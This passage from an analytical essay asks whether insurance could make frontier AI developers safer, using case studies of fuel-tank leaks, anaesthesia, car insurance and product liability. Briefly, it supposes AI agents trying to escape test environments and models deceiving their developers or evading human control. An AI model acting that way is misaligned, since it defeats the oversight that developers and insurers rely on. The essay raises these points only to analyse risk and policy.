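Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable and that insurers have kept total claims under control relative to premiums. This shows that insurers can charge enough to cover their losses, but it is weak evidence that their customers suffer fewer attacks, because higher premiums and new exclusions would also restore profits.

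### Private insurance for underground fuel tanks

The strongest evidence that insurers can reduce harm comes from petrol stations. In 1988 the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay to clean up leaks, which can poison drinking water. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that gave owners the required cover. Fuel taxes provided most of the money, and owners paid a small flat fee, however old or rusty their tanks were.

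By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) used this difference to compare the three states over 14 years, with records on about 236,000 tanks.

Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's basic price was $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. It gave a 10% discount for an advanced leak detector and charged 10% to 20% more after a leak.

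Leaks then fell faster in Michigan than in the other two states. In Michigan, an average of 6.51 of every 100 sites had a leak each year from 1990 to 1994, compared with 2.56 from 1996 to 2003. In Illinois, the rate fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Michigan's rate therefore fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, or 23% of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, this difference amounted to more than 3,000 fewer leaks and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. The comparison with Indiana gives a larger effect.

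Yin and colleagues found that Michigan's stations did not close any faster than those in Illinois. Stations that stayed open throughout the period improved more in Michigan, where they removed more of their oldest tanks. Insurers there also had an advantage over state officials, who were reluctant to refuse payment to owners who had broken the rules. Officials thought paying for the cleanup mattered more than punishing the owner.

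Other explanations for Michigan's larger drop in leaks are possible but weaker. Michigan started with older tanks, and federal law required all existing tanks to resist corrosion by the end of 1998, so leaks might have fallen more there anyway. But catching up would not explain why Michigan's rate was lower than that of Illinois in most years after 1995. Privately insured owners might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but they would have risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and a buyer would normally test the soil before purchasing the site.

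The study compares insurance priced by risk with insurance at a flat price, not with no insurance. This makes it most relevant to silent cover, under which a company's premium doesn't depend on how it uses AI. It suggests that replacing silent cover with policies priced by risk could prevent accidents. It can't show that insured developers would be more careful than developers that had to pay for accidents themselves.

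In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue on theoretical grounds that requiring insurance can work where fines and inspections fail. Small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt, and regulators can't inspect every underground storage tank, but they can easily check whether each owner has a policy. The bankruptcy argument also applies to AI start-ups and to catastrophes that would ruin a large developer. The inspection argument is weaker for frontier AI, because there are few enough developers for a regulator to inspect directly.

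### Malpractice claims and deaths under anaesthesia

Supporters of shared claims data often cite anaesthesia. In the mid-1980s American anaesthetists started the Closed Claims Project, in which doctors study malpractice insurers' files on finished cases to find out what went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the project with improving practices, which helped cause a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance easier to get.

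The figures for the fall in anaesthesia deaths are unreliable. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of earlier research, repeats the claim that anaesthesia once killed one patient in 10,000 and now kills one in 200,000, a fall of 95%, but notes that the researchers who reported this gave no data on statistical significance. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) examined death rates published between 1966 and 2000, along with recent records from two university practices. He found that mortality had been fairly stable in recent decades and that rates varied with the definitions and sources researchers used. He concluded that there was not enough evidence to support the reported decline.

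Proving an effect is difficult, as the pulse oximeter shows. This clip measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and warns the anaesthetist when it drops. According to *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, trials show that the device reduces episodes of low oxygen by 33% to 67%. The trials found no significant effect on deaths, but none was large enough to detect one. If a monitor cut the death rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, a trial would need nearly a million patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

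AI safety measures raise the same problem. A developer could test whether better monitoring halves the number of times its agents try to leave a test environment. But neither the developer nor its insurer could observe enough catastrophes to tell whether monitoring also halves their number. They would have to assume that fewer escape attempts mean fewer catastrophes, as doctors assume that fewer episodes of low oxygen mean fewer deaths.

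Insurers also played a limited part in making anaesthesia safer. They supplied the claims files, while doctors did the research and changed their own practice. New drugs and equipment arrived in the same period.

### Car insurance and road deaths

Compulsory car insurance is the clearest warning about moral hazard. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. It estimates that these laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. It then uses the laws to isolate the effect on people who bought insurance only because they had to, and finds that each fall of one percentage point in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2%.

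Together these estimates imply that compulsory insurance raised deaths by nearly 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the effect of the laws on deaths directly, the estimate was positive or negative depending on which years and variables they included. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully to avoid being caught, which offset some of the harm. The 2% figure therefore depends heavily on their method. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, provides some support for it, finding higher death rates in states that made drivers buy more cover, after allowing for other differences between states.

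Cohen and Dehejia also found evidence that liability itself makes people more careful. Some states adopted no-fault laws, under which injured drivers claim from their own insurers and have less right to sue each other, and traffic deaths rose by about 6% as a result. Earlier studies of these laws had reached conflicting conclusions, partly because most states introduced no-fault rules and compulsory insurance together.

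Insurers may have done more to improve cars than to improve driving. Trout says that they funded crash-safety ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags, which contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Better roads, seat belts and emergency medicine also contributed, so the insurers' share is unknown. A plausible reason for the difference is that insurers can crash-test cars and publish the results, but for most of the century they could not see how their customers drove.

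### Insurers that did not monitor executives

Directors and officers (D&O) insurers had reasons to supervise their customers but mostly didn't. Law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers, lawyers and others in the business for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010). They found that insurers considered a company's management and culture when setting the premium but did not monitor executives' behavior after the policy began. Executives choose the policy, and the company pays for it. They have little desire for an insurer that interferes, so one that insisted on changes could lose the customer.

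Interviews can't show how much misconduct insurance caused or prevented, so there is no effect size to compare with the one for fuel tanks. But the case closely resembles frontier AI in one respect, because the policyholders were large companies that could choose among insurers and did not want supervision.

### When liability deters useful products

Insurance can also fail because the liability it covers discourages the wrong activity. Around 1990, after a maker of defective jaw implants went bankrupt, patients began suing DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. DuPont and other large suppliers responded by refusing to sell materials for permanent implants, a business that brought them little revenue.

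In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after suppliers of implant materials became a target for lawsuits. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not change significantly. In 1998, Congress protected these suppliers from most such lawsuits.

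Patent counts don't show whether patients' health suffered, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous. But the case suggests that liability can lead suppliers whose products have many uses to avoid the riskier ones. A frontier developer whose model powers a small medical start-up's product earns little from that customer but could face a large claim if the product injures somebody. The developer might therefore forbid all medical uses, including ones that would save lives. Insurance could reduce this problem by replacing an unpredictable legal cost with a known premium, if an insurer were willing to offer cover.

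### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for success?

Four conditions help to explain why insurance worked better for fuel tanks than for cybersecurity. The table compares both with frontier AI developers.

| Condition | Fuel tanks in Michigan | Cyber insurance | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions that insurers can measure | Yes: age, material, leak detectors | Partly: some controls, often poorly checked | Partly: containment and access limits, but not a model's hidden tendencies |
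| Frequent losses | Yes: more than 1,000 leaks a year before the switch | Yes, but attackers keep changing their methods | No, for catastrophes |
| Pooled data | Yes: state records of tanks and reported leaks | Little for most of the market's history | Little, and many incident reports are confidential |
| Power to impose conditions | Strong: owners had to have cover | Weak until the losses of 2019 and 2020 | Weak: cover is voluntary and large developers can insure themselves |

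Insurers can easily check some of the precautions that matter for AI, such as whether agents under test can reach the internet and who has permission to copy a model's weights. In a 2025 IBM study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. This suggests that insurers should require such controls, though the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of unbreached companies also lacked them. There is no comparable check for whether a model will deceive its developer, which is the harder part of alignment. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make AI safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

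Losses must also be frequent enough for insurers to learn from them. With thousands of leaks on record, an insurer could see that old steel tanks leaked more and charge more to insure them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale the state laws define. Insurance for businesses that use AI agents is more promising, because small mistakes happen often. Schwarcz and Wolff themselves expect insurers to do reasonably well with self-driving cars, whose crashes are common and hard to hide. Insurers may learn from those claims how to price ordinary agent failures, but they won't learn much about a model that evades human control.

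CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association that applied the insurance industry's usual nine tests of whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three and was under strain on five more. The most serious failure was insurers' lack of information about how their customers use and control AI. Cyber insurers took about 20 years to build a mature market and, according to CSIS, never developed a good system for verifying what customers told them.

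*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a shared database of AI incidents and suggests that insurers require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. The requirement would counteract the habit of keeping evidence out of writing, but only if policyholders did not fear having to give the report to plaintiffs. A legislature could reduce that fear by protecting the reports from use in court, as some American states do for hospitals' internal safety reviews. This protection would improve insurers' data but weaken the evidence available to injured people.

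The last condition is that the insurer has power over the customer. Most petrol stations could not legally operate without cover, and many were small businesses that could not self-insure. The largest AI developers are in a much stronger position. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. An insurer that refused to cover products built on one of these providers' models would give up a large part of the market.

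After heavy losses, enough cyber insurers tightened their requirements at the same time that customers had few alternatives. AI insurers might do the same after a costly incident, but that would be too late to prevent it. The compulsory catastrophe cover that Trout proposes would let insurers impose strict requirements sooner. But it would not show which precautions work, so insurers could require expensive measures that do little for safety.
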